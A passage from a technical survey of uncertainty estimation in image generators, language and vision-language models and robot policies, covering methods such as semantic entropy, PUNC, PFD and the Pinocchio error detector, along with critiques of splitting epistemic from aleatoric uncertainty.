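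Franchi and colleagues tested whether Molmo could recognise politicians by showing it 20 real photographs of each leader. It recognised Kishida Fumio, then prime minister of Japan, in only 33 percent of his photographs. When they asked Molmo whether he appeared in generated pictures, the reported accuracy was between 62 and 88 percent, depending on the generator. Generated pictures of Kishida are unlikely to be so much more recognisable than photographs of him, so Molmo may have been answering yes for other reasons, such as seeing any middle-aged Japanese man in a suit.

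In the formula that Franchi and colleagues give for PUNC, the captioning model receives the original prompt along with the picture. If they implemented it that way, the model could repeat words from the prompt, which would hide failures.

The split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also doubtful. For vague prompts such as "An image of" followed by the name of an ImageNet class, ROUGE-L precision reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 1.00. But precision is the number of matching words divided by the length of the caption. With a 40-word caption, it cannot exceed 0.1 for a four-word prompt, whatever the picture shows, while it can reach 1 for a detailed 40-word prompt. Counting the words in the prompt, without generating any pictures, would probably give a similar AUROC.

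Franchi and colleagues also intended prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes as examples of aleatoric uncertainty, but precision had an AUROC of only 0.34 on them. BERTScore reached 0.74. However, its results on the aleatoric tests are identical to the last digit for Molmo and Llama, for every set of prompts and every generator. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so one of the two models has no reliable BERTScore results on these tests.

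Prompt length may also affect recall. Three of the four generators process at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a prompt, while the fourth, PixArt-Σ, processes up to 300. If the end of a long prompt is cut off, the absence of objects named there is not evidence about what the generator learned. This may be part of why PixArt-Σ had the highest AUROC on all three unfamiliar subjects.

The paper's most convincing results come from a test that drops the comparison of texts. Franchi and colleagues requested pictures of people of a stated race and gender in 13 jobs, then had the vision-language model answer yes or no to whether each picture matched the request. PixArt-Σ had trouble drawing a white basketball player or a white rap singer. An engineer can act on these failure regions, and finding them required only a list of combinations and a model to check the pictures, without any estimate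 of uncertainty.

### Video, and what the scores were compared with

None of these experiments used a video generator. PUNC would be the easiest method to apply to video, since it needs only a model that can describe videos, but counting matching words would work even worse than it does for pictures. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, so the count would miss the error if a video model confused them. The methods that use the weights would have to process many frames at every denoising step, and EMoE would also need several published models similar enough to share their layers.

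The experiments also compared the scores with very different things. None of the experiments in the table below had people label individual pictures as good or bad and then measured how well uncertainty ranked the bad ones first.

| Method | Tested on | Score compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECU | generator of ImageNet classes | number of training images per class | lower average uncertainty with more images |
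| EMoE | 40,000 English captions | CLIP score of each picture | average falls from 31.58 to 31.22 between the least and most uncertain quarters |
| EMoE | captions in 25 languages | average CLIP score of each language | correlation of −0.79 |
| BayesDiff, as run by Gupta and colleagues | artificial curves | a discriminator's ability to spot generated curves | filtering removes 10 to 42% of its lead |
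| FLARE | artificial curves | a discriminator's ability to spot generated curves | filtering removes 74 to 93% of its lead |
| Two pictures compared by LPIPS | four text-to-image models | whether the prompt's subject was unfamiliar | AUROC of 0.24 to 0.41 |
| PUNC with Molmo and ROUGE-L recall | four text-to-image models | whether the prompt's subject was unfamiliar | AUROC of 0.57 to 0.91 |

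## Does uncertainty predict the errors of large language, vision-language and robot models?

Testing whether uncertainty predicts errors is easier for language models than for image generators, because many questions have known correct answers. A researcher can score each answer for uncertainty, mark it right or wrong, and compute an AUROC. It is harder to determine what kind of uncertainty a language model's token probabilities reflect.

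### What a token probability reflects

A language model writes an answer $y$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer to a question $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, and the entropy over answers is 1 bit, even though both answers mean the same thing. Longer answers also get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces the length problem, but *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio as input, points out that the likelihood of an answer still doesn't separate wording from meaning.

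Doubt can also come from an ambiguous question. "Who won the cup in 1998?" could refer to football or ice hockey, and a model that has learned both results may split its probability between France and the Detroit Red Wings. Finally, the model may not have learned the fact. If asked for an obscure painter's birth year, it may spread its probability over several years. Only this last kind of doubt is epistemic, but all three can give the model's answer a probability of 0.5.

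### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning of a model's answer and leaves out uncertainty about its wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in a 2024 *Nature* article to detect hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. The method has three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
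2. Use a second language model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and put answers that do into the same group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose seven of ten answers name one painter, two name another and one names a third. The entropy is

$$0.7\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, and ten with different meanings would give 3.32 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on which group is right, so the result is still 1.16 bits if the seven matching answers are wrong. This version only counts answers, so it works for closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

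Semantic entropy detects errors reasonably well in answers to short factual questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested it on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, and found AUROCs from 0.665 on questions about a given passage (SQuAD) to 0.831 on biomedical questions (BioASQ).

It does much worse on hard questions. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and found an AUROC of 0.740 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. On 700 questions from seven difficult benchmarks, the AUROC was only 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Raising the number of samples from 10 to 40 made no difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered about a quarter of the hard questions correctly, the AUROC was 0.489.

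Hayes and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model may follow the same wrong line of reasoning every time, so its wrong answers agree. Also, the model that groups the answers was trained on pairs of short sentences and works poorly on answers several paragraphs long. If the second reason is the main one, better grouping could fix much of the problem, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

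Some single-benchmark results are also less informative than they look. The lowest AUROC, 0.352, comes from a benchmark on which Llama got only 3 of 100 questions right, so it depends on where those three answers happened to rank. LiveBench provides better evidence because Llama got 53 of 100 questions right there, and semantic entropy still reached an AUROC of only 0.404.

Sampling also requires more computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Semantic entropy took 6 times as much computation as a single answer with five samples, and 11 times as much with ten. Scores computed from token probabilities had the highest AUROC, so they are a sensible first choice for a tester who can see those probabilities.

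### Questions with more than one right answer

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help when several different answers are right. To measure how much this matters, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several (for example, either main side in the English Civil War), and one lacks the information needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1.

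The prediction rejection ratio is based on how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the most uncertain ones are discarded first. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several. The simple probability of the answer scored 0.580 and 0.417, so grouping by meaning gained very little in either case.

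For example, if a question has four equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits even though the model is never wrong. The entropy is also 2 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over four possible birth years for a painter, but then three of the four answers are wrong.

Questions with missing information cause the opposite problem, low uncertainty when the models fail. Goloburda and colleagues count a direct answer to such a question as a failure, but the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower on these questions than on questions they answered wrongly. When the researchers mixed these questions with single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

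One remedy is to have a language model write several clarified versions of the question and answer each of them. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) treats disagreement between the answers to different versions as aleatoric, because the question changes while the weights stay the same. In a deep ensemble, the weights differ and disagreement is epistemic. If the model always answers "France" to the football version of the cup question and "the Red Wings" to the ice hockey version, all of the original 1 bit of uncertainty comes from the ambiguity. But a question that asks for "one of the two main sides" needs no clarification, so this method can't remove the uncertainty from having two right answers.

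Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no calculation based only on a model's distribution over answers can isolate the epistemic part. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution over answers, $p^*$, and the model's distribution, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log_2 \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)} .$$

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is 0 if both answers are right and equally common, and 1 bit if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is too.

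This problem disappears when only one answer can be right. A model that spreads its probability over many answers can't give much of it to the right one, so high entropy guarantees a large divergence. A model with low entropy can still be wrong, but Tomov and colleagues prove that such errors must be rare if the model is accurate on average. This explains why entropy predicts errors well on trivia questions.

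To test the theory, they estimated $p^*$ for questions with several right answers by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the three components of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), the counts were 31, 32 and 25, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then measured the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger divergence also gets the higher uncertainty score. As with AUROC, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table shows the lowest and highest results across six language models, except in the last row, which covers two ensembles.

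| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA*, several right answers | AmbigQA*, several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three language models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

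The ensembles in the last row combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and used mutual information as the uncertainty score. This score predicted errors very well on trivia questions, but no better than guessing on MAQA*. For example, if one model always answers "heat", another always "fuel" and the third always "oxygen", their mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three models, even though their average prediction is almost exactly right.

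A model can diverge widely from the Wikipedia distribution and still answer correctly, so these results are less damaging for a tester than they seem. For example, a model that names oxygen 98 percent of the time and heat and fuel 1 percent each has a divergence of about 3.1 bits, although every answer is right. Goloburda and colleagues judged whether the answers were correct, and by that standard the scores got clearly worse but remained useful.

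### Doubt about the weights

Almost no one can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so researchers who want to compare plausible versions of a model vary a small number of its weights instead.

Most use adapters, which leave a trained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + AB^\top$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter whose thin matrices have eight columns each contains only 65,536. A developer can train several adapters from different starting values and treat them as an ensemble, or fit a Laplace approximation to a single adapter. The approximation's full covariance matrix would take up 17 gigabytes for the eight-column adapter, compared with about 1.1 petabytes for $W$.

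An adapter posterior measures uncertainty about what the model learned in the last stage of training and treats everything the model learned earlier as certain. If a language model learned a wrong drug dose during its original training, and the medical questions used to train the adapters never mention that drug, the model will probably give the wrong dose with every adapter. The same limitation affected the image generator whose ensemble members shared one frozen denoiser.

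Another approach adds random noise to the model's weights without any training. A tester runs the same answer through several perturbed copies of the model and applies the entropy split to each token. For example, one copy may give the year "1912" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, with the rest on "1913". The average prediction has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the average entropy of the two copies is 0.73 bits. The difference, 0.15 bits, is the epistemic part. The tester then combines the values for all tokens into one score for the answer.

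In principle this separates doubt about the weights from doubt about wording or meaning, but the amount of noise isn't set by the training data. In the earlier one-weight model $y = wx$, going from 99 to 999 training examples cut the Laplace variance by a factor of ten, whereas adding noise with a fixed variance to $w$ gives the same predictive variance in both cases. The result measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the weights, which may correlate with lack of knowledge but is not the same thing.

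### Perturbing a robot's weights

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested this idea on robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements of a robot arm. Many of these models generate movements from random noise, much as a diffusion model makes an image, so they have no token probabilities.

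The method, PFD, compares the model controlling the robot with four copies that have random low-rank noise added to some of their weights. All five receive the same starting noise, so any difference between their planned movements comes from the weights. PFD computes the variance of the movements, averages it over the last five planning steps and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

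Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated attempts after moving the objects or changing their appearance or surroundings. PFD's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for keeping the weights fixed and varying the starting noise. PFD did better in all 12 groups of tasks. This is some of the clearest evidence that varying the weights adds information about failures.

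However, another score based only on starting noise did nearly as well, averaging 0.843. It measures how widely the gripper's planned positions are spread. It beat PFD in six of the 12 groups, and its average was lower largely because it did very badly in one of them. Which property of the movements a score measures may therefore matter as much as whether the disagreement is epistemic.

On a real robot, Lee and Har trained the model to pick up a green cup and tested it with a black one. Over 50 attempts, PFD reached an AUROC of 0.862 and a detector of unfamiliar inputs reached 0.948, although the detector averaged only 0.736 in simulation. The test included only 20 failures, so part of the gap between the two methods could be chance. The detector's high score is also unsurprising, since only the colour of the cup changed.

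PFD needs no training, but Lee and Har needed failures to choose the amount of noise. For the real robot, they used 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup. The best amount of noise gave an AUROC of 0.750 on these attempts, and three times as much gave 0.400. The best amount in simulation was six times that for the real robot, so a tester can't assume that a value chosen on one system will suit another.

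### Asking the model for its confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true". Neither method identifies where the doubt comes from, which matters when a question has several right answers. In the test by Goloburda and colleagues, stated confidence had the second-highest prediction rejection ratio of the 16 scores (0.611) on questions with one right answer, but the lowest (0.262) on questions with several.

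Stated confidence also seems to predict errors better in larger models. On the single-answer questions, the ratio was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.43 for two small open models.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 17 sets of questions. They compared the model's stated confidence, its agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer), and the average of the two. For example, if two samples each state a confidence of 90 out of 100, the average is 0.95 when their answers match and 0.7 when they differ.

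| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either score alone from eight samples. This is useful because a reasoning model must generate a complete chain of steps for every sample. Del and colleagues suggest that the scores work best in mathematics because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematical problems. On law questions, stated confidence from one sample reached only 0.574.

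Hayes and colleagues got much weaker results on a harder mix of questions, many with images. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.645 for GPT-5-mini and 0.637 for GPT-5.2. The figures for mathematics may therefore not carry over to other models and tasks.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret in reasoning models, because once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the probability of the final token "B" is close to 1, however doubtful the earlier steps were. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning makes vision-language models overconfident. *Know What You Know* (2026) found that in small text models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the entropy of the final answer still predicted errors better than the entropy of the reasoning. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the AUROC was 0.778 for the answer and 0.745 for the reasoning. In one with 7 billion,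 it was 0.738 and 0.700.

### Detectors trained on labelled errors

Most of the scores so far need no information about which answers are right, apart from choosing settings such as PFD's noise level. The exception is the small network that Tomov and colleagues trained on internal activations, using questions with known answers. Other detectors learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Like the error prediction method DEUP, they can detect confident mistakes, but they depend on the failures in their training data.

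Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, built such a detector for vision-language models such as CLIP, which match an image with the most similar of several texts. The usual uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the best match. It fails when the model gives a wrong match a high probability, for example when it labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky.

ViLU trains a small network to estimate the probability that a vision-language model has matched an image to the wrong text. The network takes the model's numerical representations of the image and the chosen text, along with a weighted mixture of the representations of all the candidate texts, which can show that a very similar label was available. During training, all errors in a batch get the same extra weight, which grows as errors become rarer. If the model gets 80 percent of a batch right, each error counts $\ln(1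 + 80/20) \approx 1.6$ times as much as a correct match.

Lafon and colleagues report that ViLU consistently improves on the usual score, both on standard image classification datasets and on large collections of captioned images. They also report that BayesVLM, a Laplace approximation for the same kind of model, is worse at predicting failures. Captioned images need no extra annotation, because the model is wrong whenever it picks another image's caption. But the test images for these collections were a random 1 percent of the same data, so the results on them don't show how well ViLU would do on unfamiliar images.

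Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio, a single detector that covers many models. They collected 32,419 graded answers from seven language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 benchmarks. They trained a small vision-language model on these to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Pinocchio needs only one answer per question and does not use the weights or token probabilities of the model under test.

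Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863 on 1,953 answers to new questions, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. On the 700 hard questions where semantic entropy was slightly worse than guessing for Llama, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.811.

Part of this success comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Pinocchio also receives the names of the benchmark and the model, and without them its AUROC falls to 0.813. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 17 percent of answers were right, so always predicting "wrong" would usually be correct. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793, and it was only 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

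Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pinocchio relies only on question difficulty. They selected 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, and compared answers to the same question. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726, so it detects signs of error in the answers themselves.

Pinocchio also works on models that contributed nothing to its training. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on 13 of them and was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra. A tester can therefore benefit from failures already found in other models. Its probabilities were less reliable than its ranking. On four open models the expected calibration error was 0.259, and marking 100 answers from the new model was enough to reduce it to between 0.06 and 0.08.

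Of the wrong answers in the 1,953 test cases, Pinocchio rated 48, or about 5 percent, as more than 90 percent likely to be right. Many of these were answers to questions about photographs or charts that were well written and plausible but didn't match the image.

Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to evaluate 3,750 pictures from five text-to-image models. People had checked the pictures for 27 kinds of failure. The researchers asked Pinocchio whether each picture accurately showed what the prompt described. It reached an AUROC of 0.736 against the human labels without any training on generated pictures. The experiments on DECU, EMoE and PUNC lacked this direct comparison with human labels. However, Pinocchio, like PUNC, evaluates a finished picture and doesn't measure the generator's uncertainty.

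After Pinocchio was trained further on pictures from four of the generators, its AUROC on the fifth rose to 0.953. This figure may be too optimistic, because Pinocchio could have learned which prompts usually fail. If all five generators received the same prompts (3,750 pictures in total, 750 each), its training included labelled pictures for every prompt in the test. Until someone repeats the experiment with prompts that were not used in training, a tester with new prompts should expect a result closer to 0.736.

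## Do the estimates really measure a lack of knowledge?

A detector such as Pinocchio can find errors without measuring epistemic uncertainty. But the tester's argument assumes that researchers' estimates of this uncertainty are high where a model lacks knowledge. Kendall and Gal's estimates met one simple requirement by falling as the training set grew. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is not enough, because the popular methods leave out several kinds of ignorance and mistake some ignorance for randomness in the data. By their count, the most prominent papers on separating the two kinds of uncertainty have almost 40,000 citations, so the criticism affects a lot of other work.

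### Five sources of ignorance

Suppose a network predicts how long a taxi trip will take. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five reasons why its prediction may differ from the true average for such trips.

- Approximation error arises when no network of the chosen kind can represent the truth, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error that training introduces. Developers with limited data push networks towards simple functions, and the average network may end up too simple.
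- Data uncertainty exists because the network learned from one particular sample of trips, and another sample would have led to a different prediction.
- Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when conditions change after training, for example because the city closes a bridge.

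Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that model uncertainty nearly vanishes for deep networks. Waegeman and his later co-authors still accept this for approximation error, since a large enough network can represent almost any function. They do not accept it for estimation bias, because no developer has unlimited data and every practical training method favours some functions over others.

### Noise, bias and variance

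A classic formula from statistics shows how these sources contribute to a model's errors. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over all the training sets and random choices that could have occurred. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

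Only the noise is aleatoric. Bias and variance both come from not knowing $f$, so Jiménez and colleagues count both as epistemic. The bias contains approximation error and estimation bias. The variance divides further into a procedural part and a data part:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat f(x))\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}(\hat f(x))\big]}_{\text{data}} ,$$

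where $D$ is the training set and $\gamma$ stands for the random choices. Distributional uncertainty appears in neither formula, because both assume that nothing changes after training.

For example, suppose trips on a certain route take 20 minutes on average, with a noise variance of 4. Two equally likely training sets each produce two networks with different starting weights. The networks from one set predict 10 and 12 minutes, and those from the other predict 16 and 18. The average prediction is 14, so the squared bias is 36. The variance of the four predictions is 10, of which 1 comes from the starting weights (the procedural part) and 9 from the training data. The expected loss is 4 + 36 + 10 = 50.

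A developer has only one training set. If it is the one that leads the two networks to predict 10 and 12, their ensemble has an epistemic variance of 1, although ignorance contributes 46 to the expected loss. Adding more networks wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same trips and their disagreement would still measure only the procedural part.

Developers also deliberately accept more bias to reduce variance. Take the one-weight model $y = wx$ with a true weight of 10, a noise variance of 1 and nine training examples at $x = 1$. With a penalty of strength 1 on large weights, the prediction at $x = 1$ has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.09. Raising the penalty strength to 9 increases the squared bias to 25 and cuts the variance to 0.028. The model is much further from the truth, but anyone who looked only at the variance would conclude that it had become more certain.

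### A curve that ten networks miss

Jiménez and colleagues show the problem with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the curve

$$f(x) = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right),$$

to which they add noise with variance $x^4$. Below $x = 0.4$ the curve oscillates more than seven times, and the noise is small. Above 0.4 the curve is a gentle slope, but the noise becomes large. Its standard deviation is 0.04 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.81 at $x = 0.9$. Good estimates would therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right. The left side is also short of data, since only about 18 percent of the training points fall there.

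An ensemble of ten small networks did fairly well on the right. On the left, its predictions missed the curve, its epistemic uncertainty stayed low and its aleatoric uncertainty was far too high. The reason lies in the usual loss for networks that predict both an average and a variance:

$$\frac{(y-\hat f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{\log \hat\sigma^2(x)}{2} .$$

For a given prediction $\hat f(x)$, this loss is lowest on average when the learned variance equals the average squared error, which is $\sigma^2(x) + (f(x)-\hat f(x))^2$. The loss therefore cannot separate noise from a wrong prediction. If a network predicts 0 while a noiseless curve swings between −1 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.5, and the network learns that as its variance. If all ten members do the same, they agree perfectly, and the ensemble gives the same aleatoric and epistemic values as for a correct prediction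 at $x = 0.84$, where the real noise has a variance of 0.5.

So the error shows up in the total uncertainty, but a tester couldn't tell it apart from harmless noise. A tester who looked only at the epistemic part would miss it. More data made the ensemble more confident without fully correcting the left side.

To find out how large the variance should have been, the researchers drew 20 fresh training sets and trained ten networks on each. They compared the variance of these 200 networks with the estimates from eight methods, seven of which appear in the table. All values are averages over the test points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

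| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Bias, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.013 | 0.168 |
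| Variational network | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Training each member on a different resample did no better, although one might expect it to capture the part of the variance due to the data. None of the estimates include the bias. For the deep ensemble, the bias was 0.147. Squared to match the units of variance, it is about 0.022, three times the ensemble's epistemic estimate.

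Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods' estimates fall below the reference, and they advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Their own results include exceptions, for which this advice would mislead users. With 100 data points, the Laplace approximation's estimate was about 100 times the reference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was about 50 times. The researchers attribute such high values to these methods' failure to learn the curve from so little data.

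### Is a correct ranking enough?

A tester may not care about the exact uncertainty values, as long as the inputs with the worst predictions rank first. Jiménez and colleagues report that bias is largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates, which would undermine a ranking too. But they cite averages that compare methods, not inputs. With 100 training points, for example, the evidential network had the largest bias and the smallest epistemic variance. Such comparisons give little evidence about whether a single ensemble ranks its own inputs correctly.

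The left side of the curve is better evidence, because a single ensemble gave low epistemic uncertainty to badly wrong predictions there. This shows that the ranking can fail, though the researchers chose the curve for its difficulty. On ordinary photographs, Paplhám and colleagues found that the methods best at identifying avoidable errors were usually also best at choosing when to abstain, so rankings can be useful there.

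A test on real data gave a milder result than the artificial curve. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predicted log duration across all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on one percent of the trips estimated the variance at 0.0083 on average, so it missed about a third. It underestimated the variance for either 70 or 80 percent of the test trips (the paper gives both figures). Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation came closer on average, with 0.0106 and 0.0137.

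The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was also only 0.0004 above the reference value of about 0.122, although the gap was larger for trips with a high bias. The reference value is the estimate of an ensemble trained on all 1.2 million trips. Any bias that remains even with that much data is also in the reference, so the comparison cannot reveal it.

### Rescaling the disagreement

If an ensemble's members disagree in the right places but not strongly enough, a developer can correct this afterwards. JUCAL uses two constants to adjust the disagreement separately from each member's confidence. This can change the order in which a two-class classifier ranks its inputs, while a single constant applied to the average prediction changes the probabilities but not the order.

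In the earlier example with scores of 1 and 3, doubling the disagreement lowered the average probability of class A from 0.84 to 0.74. If both members give a second photograph a score of 1.4, its probability stays at 0.80. The first photograph is therefore the more certain of the two before the doubling and the less certain after it.

Heiss and colleagues measured whether this helps a classifier abstain on the right inputs. They averaged the error rate on accepted inputs across all rejection rates. JUCAL lowered this average on most of their text datasets, while the single constant did not change it. JUCAL needs labelled validation examples, and the researchers note that their validation sets were rather large.

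They also compared ensembles trained on all the data with ensembles trained on a tenth of it. With 50 members, rescaled epistemic uncertainty was lower on all six datasets when the ensembles had more data, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. With five members, epistemic uncertainty fell on five of the six. The theory predicts this decrease, but it is weak evidence that the estimates measure a lack of knowledge. On the oscillating curve, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty also fell with more data, including in the region where the predictions were still wrong.

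### Doubts about the split itself

The taxi and curve experiments used variance, while most work on classifiers uses mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues asked in a 2023 paper whether mutual information behaves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. Jiménez and colleagues cite that paper among those that find the usual split theoretically dubious.

Mutual information can give two disagreements different scores even when the members' probabilities are equally far apart. If one member gives class A a probability of 0.4 and another 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. With 0.8 and 1.0, it is 0.11 bits, almost four times as much. The variance of the members' probabilities is 0.01 in both cases. This is not necessarily a flaw, because moving from 0.8 to certainty is a bigger step than moving from 0.4 to 0.6 for anyone who bets on the outcome. But it means that the choice of formula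 can change which inputs a tester examines first.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) propose a family of alternatives in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*. A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and each rule gives its own pair of measures.

A more practical complaint is that the two estimates often rise and fall together. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which they were highly correlated. If the correlation is nearly perfect, a tester learns almost nothing more from the split than from the total. For networks that learn a variance, part of the explanation may be double counting. In the example of the 20-minute trip, if each network learned its own average squared error, the four learned variances would be 104, 68, 20 and 8. Their average,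 50, includes both the bias and the variance between the networks, so that variance is counted twice. But some inputs are both noisy and unfamiliar, so a correlation alone doesn't prove that either estimate is wrong.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that a more flexible model should have more epistemic uncertainty, because it can fit the same data in more ways. Yet Fellaji and Pennerath reported in 2024 that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks can collapse as the networks grow. If this also happens in much larger models, the estimates will be least informative for the models testers most want to examine. But a larger network may have learned more, so a fall in the estimate is suspicious only if the errors don't fall too.

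### Can a loss function reward honest uncertainty?

Evidential networks are meant to avoid these problems by learning a second-order distribution directly, but training labels don't show how wide that distribution should be, and Bengs and colleagues argue that no dataset could. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the coin lands heads half the time, the outcomes show the error. But the coin has only one true probability, so no sample of true probabilities exists to correct a second-order distribution in the same way.

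Most evidential losses favour complete certainty because they average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. For the common losses, which are convex, that average is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. With a concave loss, the best choice after six heads and four tails is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads, which the data already show to be false.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a uniform second-order distribution. For a coin that lands heads half the time, with the logarithmic loss (in natural units) and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, both parameters of the Dirichlet distribution become exactly $1 + 0.5/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, both are 51, however many tosses the network was trained on.

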